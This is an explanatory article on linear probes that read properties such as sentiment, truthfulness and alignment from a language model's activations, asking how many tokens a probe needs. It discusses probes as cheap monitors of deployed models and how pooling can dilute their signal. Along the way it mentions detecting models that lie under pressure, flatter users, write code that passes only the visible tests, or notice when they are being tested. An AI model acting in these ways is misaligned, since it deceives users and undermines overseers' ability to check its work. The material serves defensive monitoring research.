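# How Many Tokens a Linear Probe Needs to Read Meaning from a Language Model's Activations

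## Linear probes, activations and three ways to count tokens

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to test whether those states contain a particular piece of information. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and tried it on image classifiers. Researchers now use probes on language models to detect the language of a text, its tone, whether a statement is true, and whether a request or a reply is dangerous. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because it is only a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed. This makes probes attractive for monitoring every conversation with a deployed model.

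A probe might use the model's state at a single word or at every word of a long conversation. The phrase "number of tokens" is ambiguous, so two results that both mention "one token" can come from quite different experiments.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Different developers use different tokenizers, so the same film review can be 11 tokens long in one model and 13 in another.

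The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means the residual stream at one token position after one layer. Eleven tokens in a 32-layer model therefore give 352 activations, and anyone training a probe has to choose among layers as well as tokens.

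Each layer changes the vector h_i at position i in two steps. In the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), slightly simplified:

a_i = h_i + Attn(h_1, …, h_i)

new h_i = a_i + MLP(a_i)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that works on position i alone. The range in the first line runs only from position 1 to position i, which makes this causal attention. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sports, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. If "baseball" comes later, the vector for "bat" does not change.

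The review *The plot was slow, but I loved every minute.* has 11 tokens if each word and each punctuation mark counts as one. At "slow", the model has not reached the verdict yet. The activation there would be the same if the review ended with "and I left early", so no probe can find the verdict in it. At the final full stop, attention can bring in information from all ten earlier tokens. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recovered a sentence's subject, verb and object from the activation at its full stop alone.

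An early activation can still support a guess about later tokens, but in ordinary text only a few tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict a later token from an earlier activation in continuations that the model itself had written. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was hard to distinguish from the accuracy of a baseline based only on token frequency.

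### The probe and how to score it

A linear probe gives an activation h the score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "positive review", say, and a score below zero "negative review". The language model itself stays unchanged. For a property with more than two values, such as language, the probe keeps one set of weights per value and picks the highest score.

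The most common way to find w and b is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The version in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) minimises

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

over N labelled sentences, where y is 1 or 0. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and a few dozen examples would simply memorise them.

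Difference-of-means training needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples to get the probe's direction, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The probe then measures how far an activation lies along the line from the negative average to the positive one. This method provides no natural zero point, so the threshold has to be chosen separately, for instance at the midpoint between the two averages.

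Accuracy, the share of examples that the probe labels correctly, depends on that threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two positive reviews score 5.2 and 4.1 and two negative ones score 3.0 and 2.2. The AUROC is 1 because both positives score above both negatives, but with a threshold of zero the probe labels all four reviews positive and its accuracy is 50%. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose AUROC in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* because no single threshold was comparable across their two training methods, or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

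Their results also suggest that the training method matters less than some other choices. On 2,984 real conversations labeled as high or low stakes, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 and difference of means reached 0.737, with both averaging over tokens in the same way. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, a difference-of-means probe scored highest, at 0.879.

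It is a little surprising that a tool as crude as a linear probe works on a deep, nonlinear network. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer an explanation based on the network's architecture. Attention moves information between tokens through linear maps, and another linear map turns the last activation into scores for the next word, so whatever the model sends through these channels must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. To test this, they gave a small network a nonlinear output stage. The network solved its arithmetic task about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. Their theorem covers only features that a linear map can decode, however, so finding out whether deception, for example, is one of them takes an experiment.

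### Tokens seen, tokens read, words decoded

*Tokens seen* is the number of tokens the model has processed when the activation is taken. In the film review, that is four at "slow" and eleven at the full stop. *Tokens read* is the number of positions whose activations the probe uses. A probe on the full stop alone reads one token, even though the model has seen eleven. If the probe averages over the whole review, it reads eleven. Pooling is any rule that combines several tokens into one score.

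*Words decoded* counts the words that a different kind of tool produces when it translates a single activation into the model's vocabulary. For example, someone might keep the five words that best match the activation at the full stop, and those words need not occur in the review. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes one such method, which approximates an activation by a weighted sum of at most 25 word directions. The 25 is a number of vocabulary entries and doesn't measure how much text is needed.

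| What someone does with the review | Tokens seen | Tokens read | Words decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the activation at "slow" | 4 | 1 | none |
| Probe the activation at the full stop | 11 | 1 | none |
| Average over the whole review | 11 | 11 | none |
| Translate the full stop into five words | 11 | 1 | 5 |

A probe's result can depend entirely on tokens that the model has seen but the probe doesn't read. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs for deception, the conversation is 56 tokens long and the probe reads seven of them, the beginning of a fact about Pluto. Those seven tokens are identical in the honest and deceptive versions. Only the system prompt, which tells the model to be honest or deceptive, differs, and the probe doesn't read it. Three of their five probes still separated held-out pairs of this kind perfectly, because attention had carried the difference forward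 into the activations at the seven tokens. It would be misleading to say that deception is readable from seven tokens, since the probe couldn't tell the two versions apart without the system prompt in front of them.

The number of labelled training examples is separate from all three token counts. Eighty labelled reviews are 80 training examples whether the probe reads one token of each review or every token. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) varied the number of examples from 10 to 590 for probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. With 80 examples, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed several times as many. Each example was a conversation of up to 1,024 tokens, so 80 examples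 could yield about 80,000 activations.

A count of "ten examples" may include only the positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples, but their main spam experiment also used 1,750 negative ones, so those probes learned from far more than ten examples in total. This design is sensible for a rare behaviour because examples of normal behaviour are easy to collect.

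### What the labels are

For *language*, the label is the language of the text, which is English for the film review. For *sentiment*, the label is positive or negative. The choice of token matters for sentiment. The review, for example, sounds negative until the eighth token but ends positive.

*Truthfulness* needs a different sort of text, because nobody could look up whether "I loved every minute" is true. Truth datasets mostly consist of short factual statements labeled true or false. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses statements about cities, inventors, animals, chemical elements and other topics. When the text is a model's answer to a question, the label indicates whether the answer is correct.

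*Alignment* is the loosest of the four properties and covers several kinds of label. One is whether a user's request is harmful. Another is whether the reply is harmful, which Checkervarty defines as whether following it could plausibly injure a person. A reply is deceptive only if it conflicts with what the model has the information to say, so a false answer isn't enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral prompting, then looked at its replies under pressure to say something else. This filter separates lies from mistakes. Another kind of label covers misaligned text or reasoning, where the output works against what the user or developer wanted. Tiwari and colleagues also looked at a case with a fairly objective label, program code that passes the tests the model can see but fails the hidden ones.

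These labels vary in quality far more than language labels do. In Checkervarty's data, GPT-4o supplied the high-stakes labels. For harmful replies, two language-model judges had to agree with the intended label, and people checked 30–40% of the examples. A probe's AUROC measures agreement with the labels, including their errors.

### Two ceilings

An AUROC of 0.88 from one token means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, recommends setting both lower and upper bounds. Two upper bounds matter for token budgets.

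The full-text probe is a linear probe that can read every token. The gap between its accuracy and a one-token probe's is the accuracy lost by reading only one token. Full-model accuracy is how well the language model does the same task when prompted or fine-tuned to answer. The gap between that and the full-text probe's accuracy is the accuracy lost by using a linear probe. In an invented example, a one-token probe gets 88% right, the full-text probe 91% and the prompted model 97%. Reading more tokens could then be expected to recover about three points. Recovering the other six would need a better probe, better training data or the model itself.

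Neither ceiling is a strict limit. A full-text probe can lose to a one-token probe if its pooling rule dilutes one informative token with many uninformative ones. Full-model accuracy can also be far lower than probe accuracy. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models from the Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families on 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. With the premises taken as true, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt gave the right answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own Yes or No was right 35–53% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled questions whose premises agree with common sense, while the prompted models had no labelled examples. Fine-tuning the model would remove that advantage, so it matters whether a paper reports full-model accuracy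 for a prompted or a fine-tuned model.

Some published ceilings differ from both of these. Checkervarty's ceiling is the score of the same probe when it is trained directly on the kind of data it is tested on, about 0.98 for all three concepts. The gap below that ceiling shows how much performance is lost by training on synthetic data, not the effect of the token budget.

### Readable is not the same as used

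A successful probe shows that information can be read from an activation, but, as Belinkov stresses, it does not show that the model uses that information. The probe and the model are trained separately, and the model's later layers may not use what the probe picks up.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the difference for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

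This may not matter much for a monitor, since a score that reliably separates dangerous text from harmless text is useful whatever the model does with the underlying information. But it matters to anyone who wants to conclude that the model "knows" it is lying, or to change the model's behaviour by editing the direction that the probe found. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is merely correlated with the property in its training data, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. For example, a sentiment probe that has learned only to detect the word "loved" would do well on our film review but badly on "I would have loved a refund".

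## Which tokens to read and how to combine them

A text of 300 tokens has 300 activations at each layer, and a probe has to turn them into one score. In published comparisons, the choice of method changes AUROC by between almost zero and about 0.1, depending on the property and the length of the text.

Let s_t = w·h_t + b be the score of token t, and let T be the number of tokens. Researchers use a pooling rule both in training, to find w and b, and when they score new texts. They usually use the same rule both times, but when they don't, a good rule can look worse than it is.

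We can compare the rules on the film review *The plot was slow, but I loved every minute.* Suppose a probe gives its eleven tokens the invented scores 0, 0, 0, −2, 0, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1 and 2. The −2 belongs to "slow", the 3 to "loved" and the final 2 to the full stop.

| Rule | Formula | Tokens read | Score for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | 1 | 2.0 |
| First token | s_1 | 1 | 0.0 |
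| Mean | (1/T) Σ s_t | 11 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | max s_t | 11 | 3.0 |
| Softmax weighting | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t = exp(βs_t) / Σ exp(βs_j) | 11 | 2.0 (for β = 1) |
| Attention probe | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_j) | 11 | depends on q |
| Maximum of rolling means | max over t of (s_{t−m+1} + … + s_t)/m | 11 | 1.7 (for m = 3) |

The numbers in the last column are not comparable with one another, so each rule needs its own threshold. In practice, w would also change, because training under a different rule produces a different direction.

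### Reading a single token

The last token is a common default. In a causal model, it is the only position whose activation can draw on the whole text, and using it requires storing only one vector and computing one score per text. But the model also uses that activation to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the property of interest. The choice of which token counts as last also matters. It can be the end of the user's text, a formatting marker after it, the end of the model's reply, or the end of a question the researcher has added. In a long answer, the token where the exact answer ends can be a better choice than the final full stop.

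The practice of reading the first token comes from BERT, an older language model in which attention runs in both directions and training sets aside a special first token for tasks about the whole text. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself. It is often a start marker that is identical in every text. Its activation is then identical too, so no probe can use it to tell texts apart. Agarwal (2026) compared 19 pooling rules in *POOLBENCH* and measured an AUROC of 0.50 for reading the first token. A second rule in the benchmark, named after BERT's special token, has the same written formula but an AUROC of 0.66. The two rules must differ in practice, perhaps in whether the start marker counts as a token.

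### Means and maxima

For a linear probe, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the activations first:

(1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b) = w·((1/T) Σ h_t) + b

A researcher can store one average activation vector per text and train the probe on these vectors. Averaging cancels out some of the noise in individual tokens and uses every part of the text, but it gives uninformative tokens as much weight as informative ones.

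The maximum token score suits a property that shows up in one place, such as a single dangerous request in a long document. It also lets a monitor raise the alarm as soon as one token crosses the threshold, because later tokens can't lower the maximum. But longer harmless texts are more likely to cause false alarms. If 1% of harmless tokens scored above the threshold, independently of one another, 63% of harmless 100-token texts would contain at least one such token.

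"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value of each activation dimension across tokens and training a probe on the resulting vector, as in Agarwal's benchmark. That vector may take its first value from token 3 and its second from token 90, so it need not match the activation at any token. We can therefore infer little about one kind of max pooling from results for the other.

### Softmax weighting, attention and rolling windows

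*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced two compromises between the mean and the maximum. One is softmax weighting, an average in which high-scoring tokens count for more, by an amount set by β in the table. At β = 0 it is the plain mean, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. Softmax weighting adds no weights to train.

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in each window of m neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. It is less sensitive to a single outlying score than the plain maximum is, but a short passage can still raise it. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. The exponential moving average is an older, related method that gives each new token weight α and multiplies the weights of all earlier tokens by 1 − α. With α = 0.5, a common setting, it is about as steady as a plain average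 of three tokens, so it smooths much less than a 40-token window does.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight, using a second list of weights, q, to give token t a weight that grows with q·h_t. Softmax weighting uses a token's score to set its weight, but an attention probe can give a large weight to a token without a high score. The probe is not strictly linear, because the token weights depend on the activations. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested a version that has several such pairs of lists, called heads, and adds their outputs. It also has a learned bias towards earlier or later positions. If q and the bias are zero, the probe takes the mean over tokens, and if the bias towards later positions is extremely strong, it reads only the last token.

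Attention weights have to add up to one, which is a problem in long texts. Suppose one crucial token has a value of q·h that is 5 higher than that of every other token. Its weight is then e⁵ ≈ 148 times theirs. In a text of 100 tokens it gets 60% of the total weight, but in a text of 10,000 tokens it gets 1.5%. Google DeepMind researchers ran into this kind of dilution when they built monitors for cyberattack requests. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe it, they replaced the weighted average with a separate maximum for each head and added the maxima together:

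s = Σ_heads max_t (v_head · y_t)

Here v_head is the head's list of scoring weights and y_t is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. They also tried taking an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeping the highest average. These rules let them train on short texts and then score long ones. They found that training directly on long texts raised the training cost more than tenfold.

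### A toy model of averaging

A simple calculation shows how much averaging could gain. It is an illustration, and real token scores will not follow it exactly. Suppose that half of all texts are positive and half negative. Token scores have a mean of +μ in positive texts and −μ in negative ones, and they scatter around that mean in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Within a text, the errors of any two tokens have correlation ρ. The average of k token scores still has mean ±μ, but its variance is

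σ² · (1 + (k−1)ρ) / k

With a threshold at zero, the accuracy is therefore

Φ( (μ/σ) · √( k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) ) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With μ/σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, one token gives an accuracy of about 69%, four tokens give 79% and sixteen give 84%. Accuracy can't exceed 87% however many tokens the probe reads, because the fraction under the square root approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Even an unlimited number of correlated tokens is therefore only as informative as five independent ones. Without any correlation, sixteen tokens would give 98%. How fast accuracy rises with the number of tokens thus depends on how similar their errors are, which can't be determined from the accuracy of a single token.

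The formula also assumes that every token is informative. Suppose only 4 of 100 independent tokens carry signal, with μ/σ = 2 for those four and zero for the rest. Averaging all 100 gives an accuracy of about 79%, while averaging just the four gives nearly 100%. In general, if m of n independent tokens carry signal and the probe averages all n, the number inside Φ is (μ/σ)·m/√n. Adding 900 uninformative tokens to the same text therefore lowers the accuracy to 60%.

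With these numbers, taking the maximum does slightly worse than taking the mean. It is right about 74% of the time with the best possible threshold, because the highest of 96 noisy scores is often as high as a real signal. The maximum does better when the signal is concentrated. If a single token out of 100 has μ/σ = 4, the mean is right 66% of the time and the maximum 87%. A rolling window can concentrate the signal in this way. If the four informative tokens from before are neighbours, averaging each run of four tokens turns them into one peak that stands out as strongly as that single token, and the maximum of these averages is right at least 87% of the time.

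### Do later tokens carry more?

The usual argument for reading the last token is that later activations can draw on more text, but the model might overwrite or scramble information from earlier tokens. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) proves that, under a certain assumption, later positions carry at least as much information as earlier ones. The paper is about saving memory when fine-tuning models, but its theorem concerns linear readouts, which include linear probes.

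The assumption is that for each position t there is a single matrix A_t, the same for every text, such that

h_t = A_t h_{t+1} + ε_t

where A_t never makes a vector longer and the error ε_t is small. In other words, one fixed linear recipe recovers each activation from the next one. Given this, the basic idea takes one line. For any probe direction w at position t,

w·h_t = (A_tᵀw)·h_{t+1} + w·ε_t

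so a probe at position t+1 with weights A_tᵀw produces almost the same scores, and its weights are no larger. Kowsher and Chen state the result in terms of a matrix K_t that contains the dot product of every pair of the N training texts' activations at position t:

K_{t+1} ⪰ K_t − δ_t I, with δ_t = Nσ_t(2β_{t+1} + σ_t)

Here σ_t is the largest error, β_{t+1} is the length of the longest activation at t+1, and ⪰ means the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues. If the errors are zero, a linear readout at t+1 can fit every labelling of the training texts that one at t can fit.

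The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that one matrix can undo attention's effect in all the texts. This isn't obviously true, because attention moves different information in different texts. When Kowsher and Chen fitted such matrices on SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, and on Llama-3-8B, the errors were no bigger than rounding errors. But they used 512 texts, and the smaller model's activations have 576 numbers. A linear map can fit almost any data perfectly when there are fewer texts than numbers. They reply, correctly, that the theorem is only about the texts used for fitting, but people who train probes want to use them on new texts.

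In a separate check of whether A_t lengthens vectors, they fitted the matrix to the output of an attention step that took both h_t and h_{t+1} as inputs. Because h_t was already an input, this is a weak test of whether h_{t+1} alone contains it. The matrix roughly met the length condition in layers 3 to 23 of 30, but in some later layers it lengthened some vectors by a factor of about 1.7.

The direct measurements are more persuasive. On Llama-3-8B, with texts of 48 tokens, a linear probe's accuracy on new texts rose from near chance at position 1 to about 80% at position 45. On SmolLM2-360M, Kowsher and Chen trained probes at four successive positions for four tasks. At layer 24 of 32, accuracy rose from the first position to the last, from 57.1% to 90.3% for classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences and from 50.7% to 82.4% for judging whether two questions mean the same thing.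 Accuracy rose at every step in all 16 combinations of task and layer. For sentiment, pooling over the whole sentence did no better than using the last position, with accuracies of 87.4% for mean pooling, 88.6% for max pooling and 90.3% for attention pooling.

The experiment supports the ordering of the positions but doesn't establish how many tokens are enough. Kowsher and Chen number the positions 1 to 4, but these can hardly be the first four tokens of the text, since nobody can tell whether two questions match before the second one has begun.

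### The last token against the mean and the maximum

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) make the cleanest comparison for truthfulness and sentiment in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used three models from different families: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They read a layer slightly below the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used the first 120 words of 2,000 Yelp reviews.

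Their probe starts from the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, and corrects it for the spread within each class:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Σ_W describes how much texts with the same label differ, so the correction gives less weight to directions in which they differ a lot. Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on one set of held-out texts and measured AUROC on another. For truthfulness, they pooled only the tokens in the answer, and for sentiment, they pooled the whole excerpt. The last two columns of the table give the change in AUROC compared with reading the last token.

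| Property | Model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

A probe that read one token reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on truthfulness and 0.97–0.98 on sentiment. Averaging over the answer's tokens slightly lowered the AUROC on truthfulness, and the drop was statistically significant for Llama and Gemma. This is plausible because the early tokens often come before the word that makes the answer true or false. On sentiment, averaging did slightly better in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker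 suggest that averaging does no harm here because sentiment is spread over the whole review. The last token did well on sentiment even though the 120-word limit would have cut longer reviews off at an arbitrary point.

The maximum did worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10, but its probe was at a disadvantage. For the mean, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a new direction to the averaged activations. For the maximum, they took the direction fitted at the last token and applied it to every token, where activations have different averages and spread. They also tried scoring with the maximum using a direction fitted to averaged activations, and this never beat the last token. They did not fit a direction to individual tokens from all positions. The result is a good reason not to run a last-token probe on every token, but it is much weaker evidence about a probe trained with the maximum from the start.

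### Seventeen concepts and nineteen rules

Agarwal's benchmark is broader, covering 17 concepts, including film-review sentiment, toxicity, academic tone, hedging and causation. It uses the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most passages are 300–500 tokens long, and most concepts have 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. A software fault made one of the 19 rules duplicate the mean. The table gives the average AUROC over all concepts and models for some of the other rules.

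| Rule | Tokens read | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.502 |
| Last token | 1 | 0.764 |
| One random token | 1 | 0.765 |
| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 4 | 0.760 |
| Mean of the last 8 tokens | 8 | 0.761 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 16 | 0.766 |
| Mean of all tokens | all | 0.770 |
| Mean of four chunk means | all | 0.780 |
| Maximum of each number in the activation | all | 0.748 |

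Probes did as well reading a random token as reading the last one, which is evidence against the idea that later tokens always carry more information. The last token did better on Llama, but the random token did better on Gemma and Mistral. Many of the concepts are matters of style, and academic prose, for example, is presumably recognizable from the first sentence on.

In the benchmark, averaging the last four tokens instead of reading only the last one made no difference. In the toy model, by contrast, a single token with μ/σ = 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.76, and averaging four of them with a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to 0.87. Probes on neighbouring tokens at the end of a passage probably make much the same errors, so someone who can read only four tokens may do better to spread them out, though the benchmark doesn't test that directly.

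The winning rule splits the passage into four equal chunks, averages each and then averages the four results. This is exactly the plain mean when the passage divides evenly. In a passage of 301 tokens, the final chunk is three tokens shorter than the others, so each of its tokens counts about 3% more than in a plain mean. The difference would be noticeable only in the short passages used for toxicity and deference. It seems unlikely to raise AUROC by 0.01, which is also about the uncertainty that Agarwal calculated in advance for averages over the concepts. Treating the two rules as equivalent seems safest.

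The overall averages hide large differences between concepts. For six concepts, every competitive rule scores above 0.90, so the choice of rule hardly matters. Causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality average between 0.39 and 0.41. With about 1,400 passages, a score of 0.39 means that the probe ranks passages the wrong way round more often than luck would explain, although Agarwal calls these scores close to chance. This may be because the negative passages for these four concepts are edited copies of the positive ones. If a passage is in the training data and its near-identical copy is in the test data, the probe will tend to give the copy the original's label, which is wrong.

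Six concepts, including sentiment and toxicity, fall in between, with AUROCs of 0.70–0.90, and pooling does matter for them. The chunked mean beat the last token by 0.04–0.11 on every concept and model. This is a much bigger advantage for averaging than Sadeghi and Becker found on reviews, but their texts were shorter and their last-token scores left little room for improvement. Agarwal also picked each model's layer by how well the plain mean did there, which for Llama meant the last of the three candidate layers. That favours averaging somewhat, although the rules ranked similarly at the other layers.

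Choosing tokens by their grammatical role didn't help. Using only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave 0.768, about the same as using everything, and using only names gave 0.738. A scheme that gives less weight to common words did very badly, at 0.606. It also removes the main direction of variation from the activations, so the common words may not be to blame. (Another way to select positions is by how strongly their activations translate into particular words.)

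### When learned weights help

EleutherAI compared attention probes with the simpler rules on two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Averaging beat using the last token on most datasets in a first collection, which included bank customers' queries, news topics, product reviews and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Using the last token worked better than averaging on a second collection, from the earlier study *Neurons in a Haystack*.

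On the first collection, an attention probe with eight heads mostly outperformed the mean, while a single head had mixed results. On the second, even one head improved on the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. An attention probe can imitate the last-token rule exactly, so training must either fail to find that solution or overfit. The training algorithm also mattered for the mean probe. Eight heads always beat a mean probe trained with the same algorithm, but only mostly beat one trained with a better-suited algorithm. A paper that reports a gain from attention should therefore say how well the simpler probe was trained.

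McKenzie and colleagues got a more favourable result when they probed Llama-3.3-70B for whether a conversation was high-stakes. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean were the best rules and performed similarly, while the last token did poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation. The maximum and the rolling maximum came close to these three only on a set of medical texts, where a few specific words may determine whether the stakes are high. With little training data, the mean did best. So an attention probe is worth trying when there are plenty of labelled examples, and otherwise the mean seems a sensible default for this kind of text.

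### The same dataset, different winners

The best rule for choosing or combining tokens can vary by topic, even when the models and the type of text stay the same. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news articles. They used 2,000 labelled sentences per topic and four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The last token gave the highest accuracy for environmental topics (95.1%), while max pooling gave the highest for social (92.2%) and governance (86.4%) topics.

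Some of these wins are too small to mean anything. On the environmental topic, the last token and the maximum were within 0.4 percentage points of each other in every model, which is less than the margin of error of about one point. On the social topic, the maximum beat the last token by 0.7 to 1.9 points in all four models, which is more convincing.

The wording of the prompt made a bigger difference. Hazenoot and colleagues usually placed each sentence inside a prompt that asked about the topic, so the last token came after the question as well as the sentence. They tried seven wordings for governance on three of the models. Accuracy varied between wordings by 3 to 5 points for last-token probes and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for mean-pooled probes. For last-token probes, the sentence without any question was the worst option in all three models. On Gemma-4-31B-it it gave 83.0%, compared with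 87.8% for the best question. Asking the model about the property before reading the last token can therefore improve accuracy more than switching to another pooling rule. However, processing the question requires extra computation, and a monitor that only reuses activations from an ordinary conversation can't add one.

Averaging also has an advantage for measuring how much of a text is about a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs, varied how many of the sentences were on the topic, and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. With averaging, the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order matches perfectly, was between 0.82 and 0.93 across models and topics. With whichever rule had been most accurate at classifying single sentences, it was between 0.61 and 0.89.

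## How to measure accuracy against the number of tokens

Most published comparisons are between probes that read a single token and probes that read the whole text. Anyone choosing a token budget also needs to know the accuracy for lengths in between, plotted as a curve against k, the number of tokens the probe reads.

Nobody seems to have published a curve of accuracy against the number of tokens for language, sentiment, truthfulness and alignment on the same models. Sadeghi and Becker come closest to a common design, but they cover only truthfulness and sentiment, and they compare the last token with the whole text. Agarwal's benchmark includes rules that use 1, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, but many of its concepts concern style. A comparison across all four properties therefore has to combine studies with different models, texts and metrics. The difference in metrics alone can mislead, because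 an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 89% in the toy model of averaging.

### Drawing the curve

Plotting accuracy against k, the number of tokens the probe reads, requires one property and the same labelled texts at every k, with a full-text probe's accuracy as the ceiling. If a study instead uses every text with at least k tokens, the short texts drop out as k grows, and accuracy may rise only because longer texts are easier to classify.

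The layer should come from data that plays no part in the final score, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which has 56 examples per feature, even a random direction reached a balanced accuracy of 0.641 at the best of 28 layers. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each label, so guessing between two labels gives 0.5.)

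Sadeghi and Becker chose their layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth, and later checked ten depths. AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any model and property across the layers at three eighths of the depth or higher. Truthfulness probes reached 0.82–0.89 at one eighth of the depth, compared with 0.96–0.97 at the chosen layer. The exact layer hardly matters in the upper part of these models, but using a very early one would make any number of tokens look inadequate.

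The order in which the layer and the token rule are chosen can also bias the result. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), in its tuning on Llama-3.3-70B, first searched for the five layers where averaging over tokens worked best, then compared averaging with other ways of using the tokens. Averaging performed best, but another rule might have done better at a layer that the first step had discarded. A token curve is fairer if the layer is chosen separately at each k, or if one layer is fixed before looking at any results.

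The k tokens can be the first ones, the last ones, a random sample or a deliberate selection. With the first k tokens, the model has processed only those tokens, so the curve shows how early the property becomes readable. With the last k, the model has processed the entire text even at k = 1. Random samples show how widely the signal is spread, and each k needs several draws. Selected tokens show how accurate a probe could be with few tokens if someone knew which ones to use.

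These choices can matter as much as k does. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from one token in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their accuracy was 85.5–87.4% at the end of the prompt and 75.4–77.4% at the twentieth token of the model's continuation, a drop of 8 to 12 points, even though the model had processed more tokens by then.

A poor score at one position is weak evidence that the information is missing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. At the last token, the probes worked best in the middle or later layers for five of six models. For the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, accuracy was near chance in all but the first few layers, so the researchers also averaged the probe's score over the whole prompt.

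Counting token positions back from the end is unreliable when a chat template adds formatting after the text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that Llama's header for the assistant's turn is several tokens long. The third-last token may therefore be formatting in one model and part of the user's sentence in another. It is safer to define a position by its role, such as the last token of the user's text. Tokenizers also differ, so the same number of tokens covers different amounts of text in different models.

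### Choosing good positions and retraining the probe

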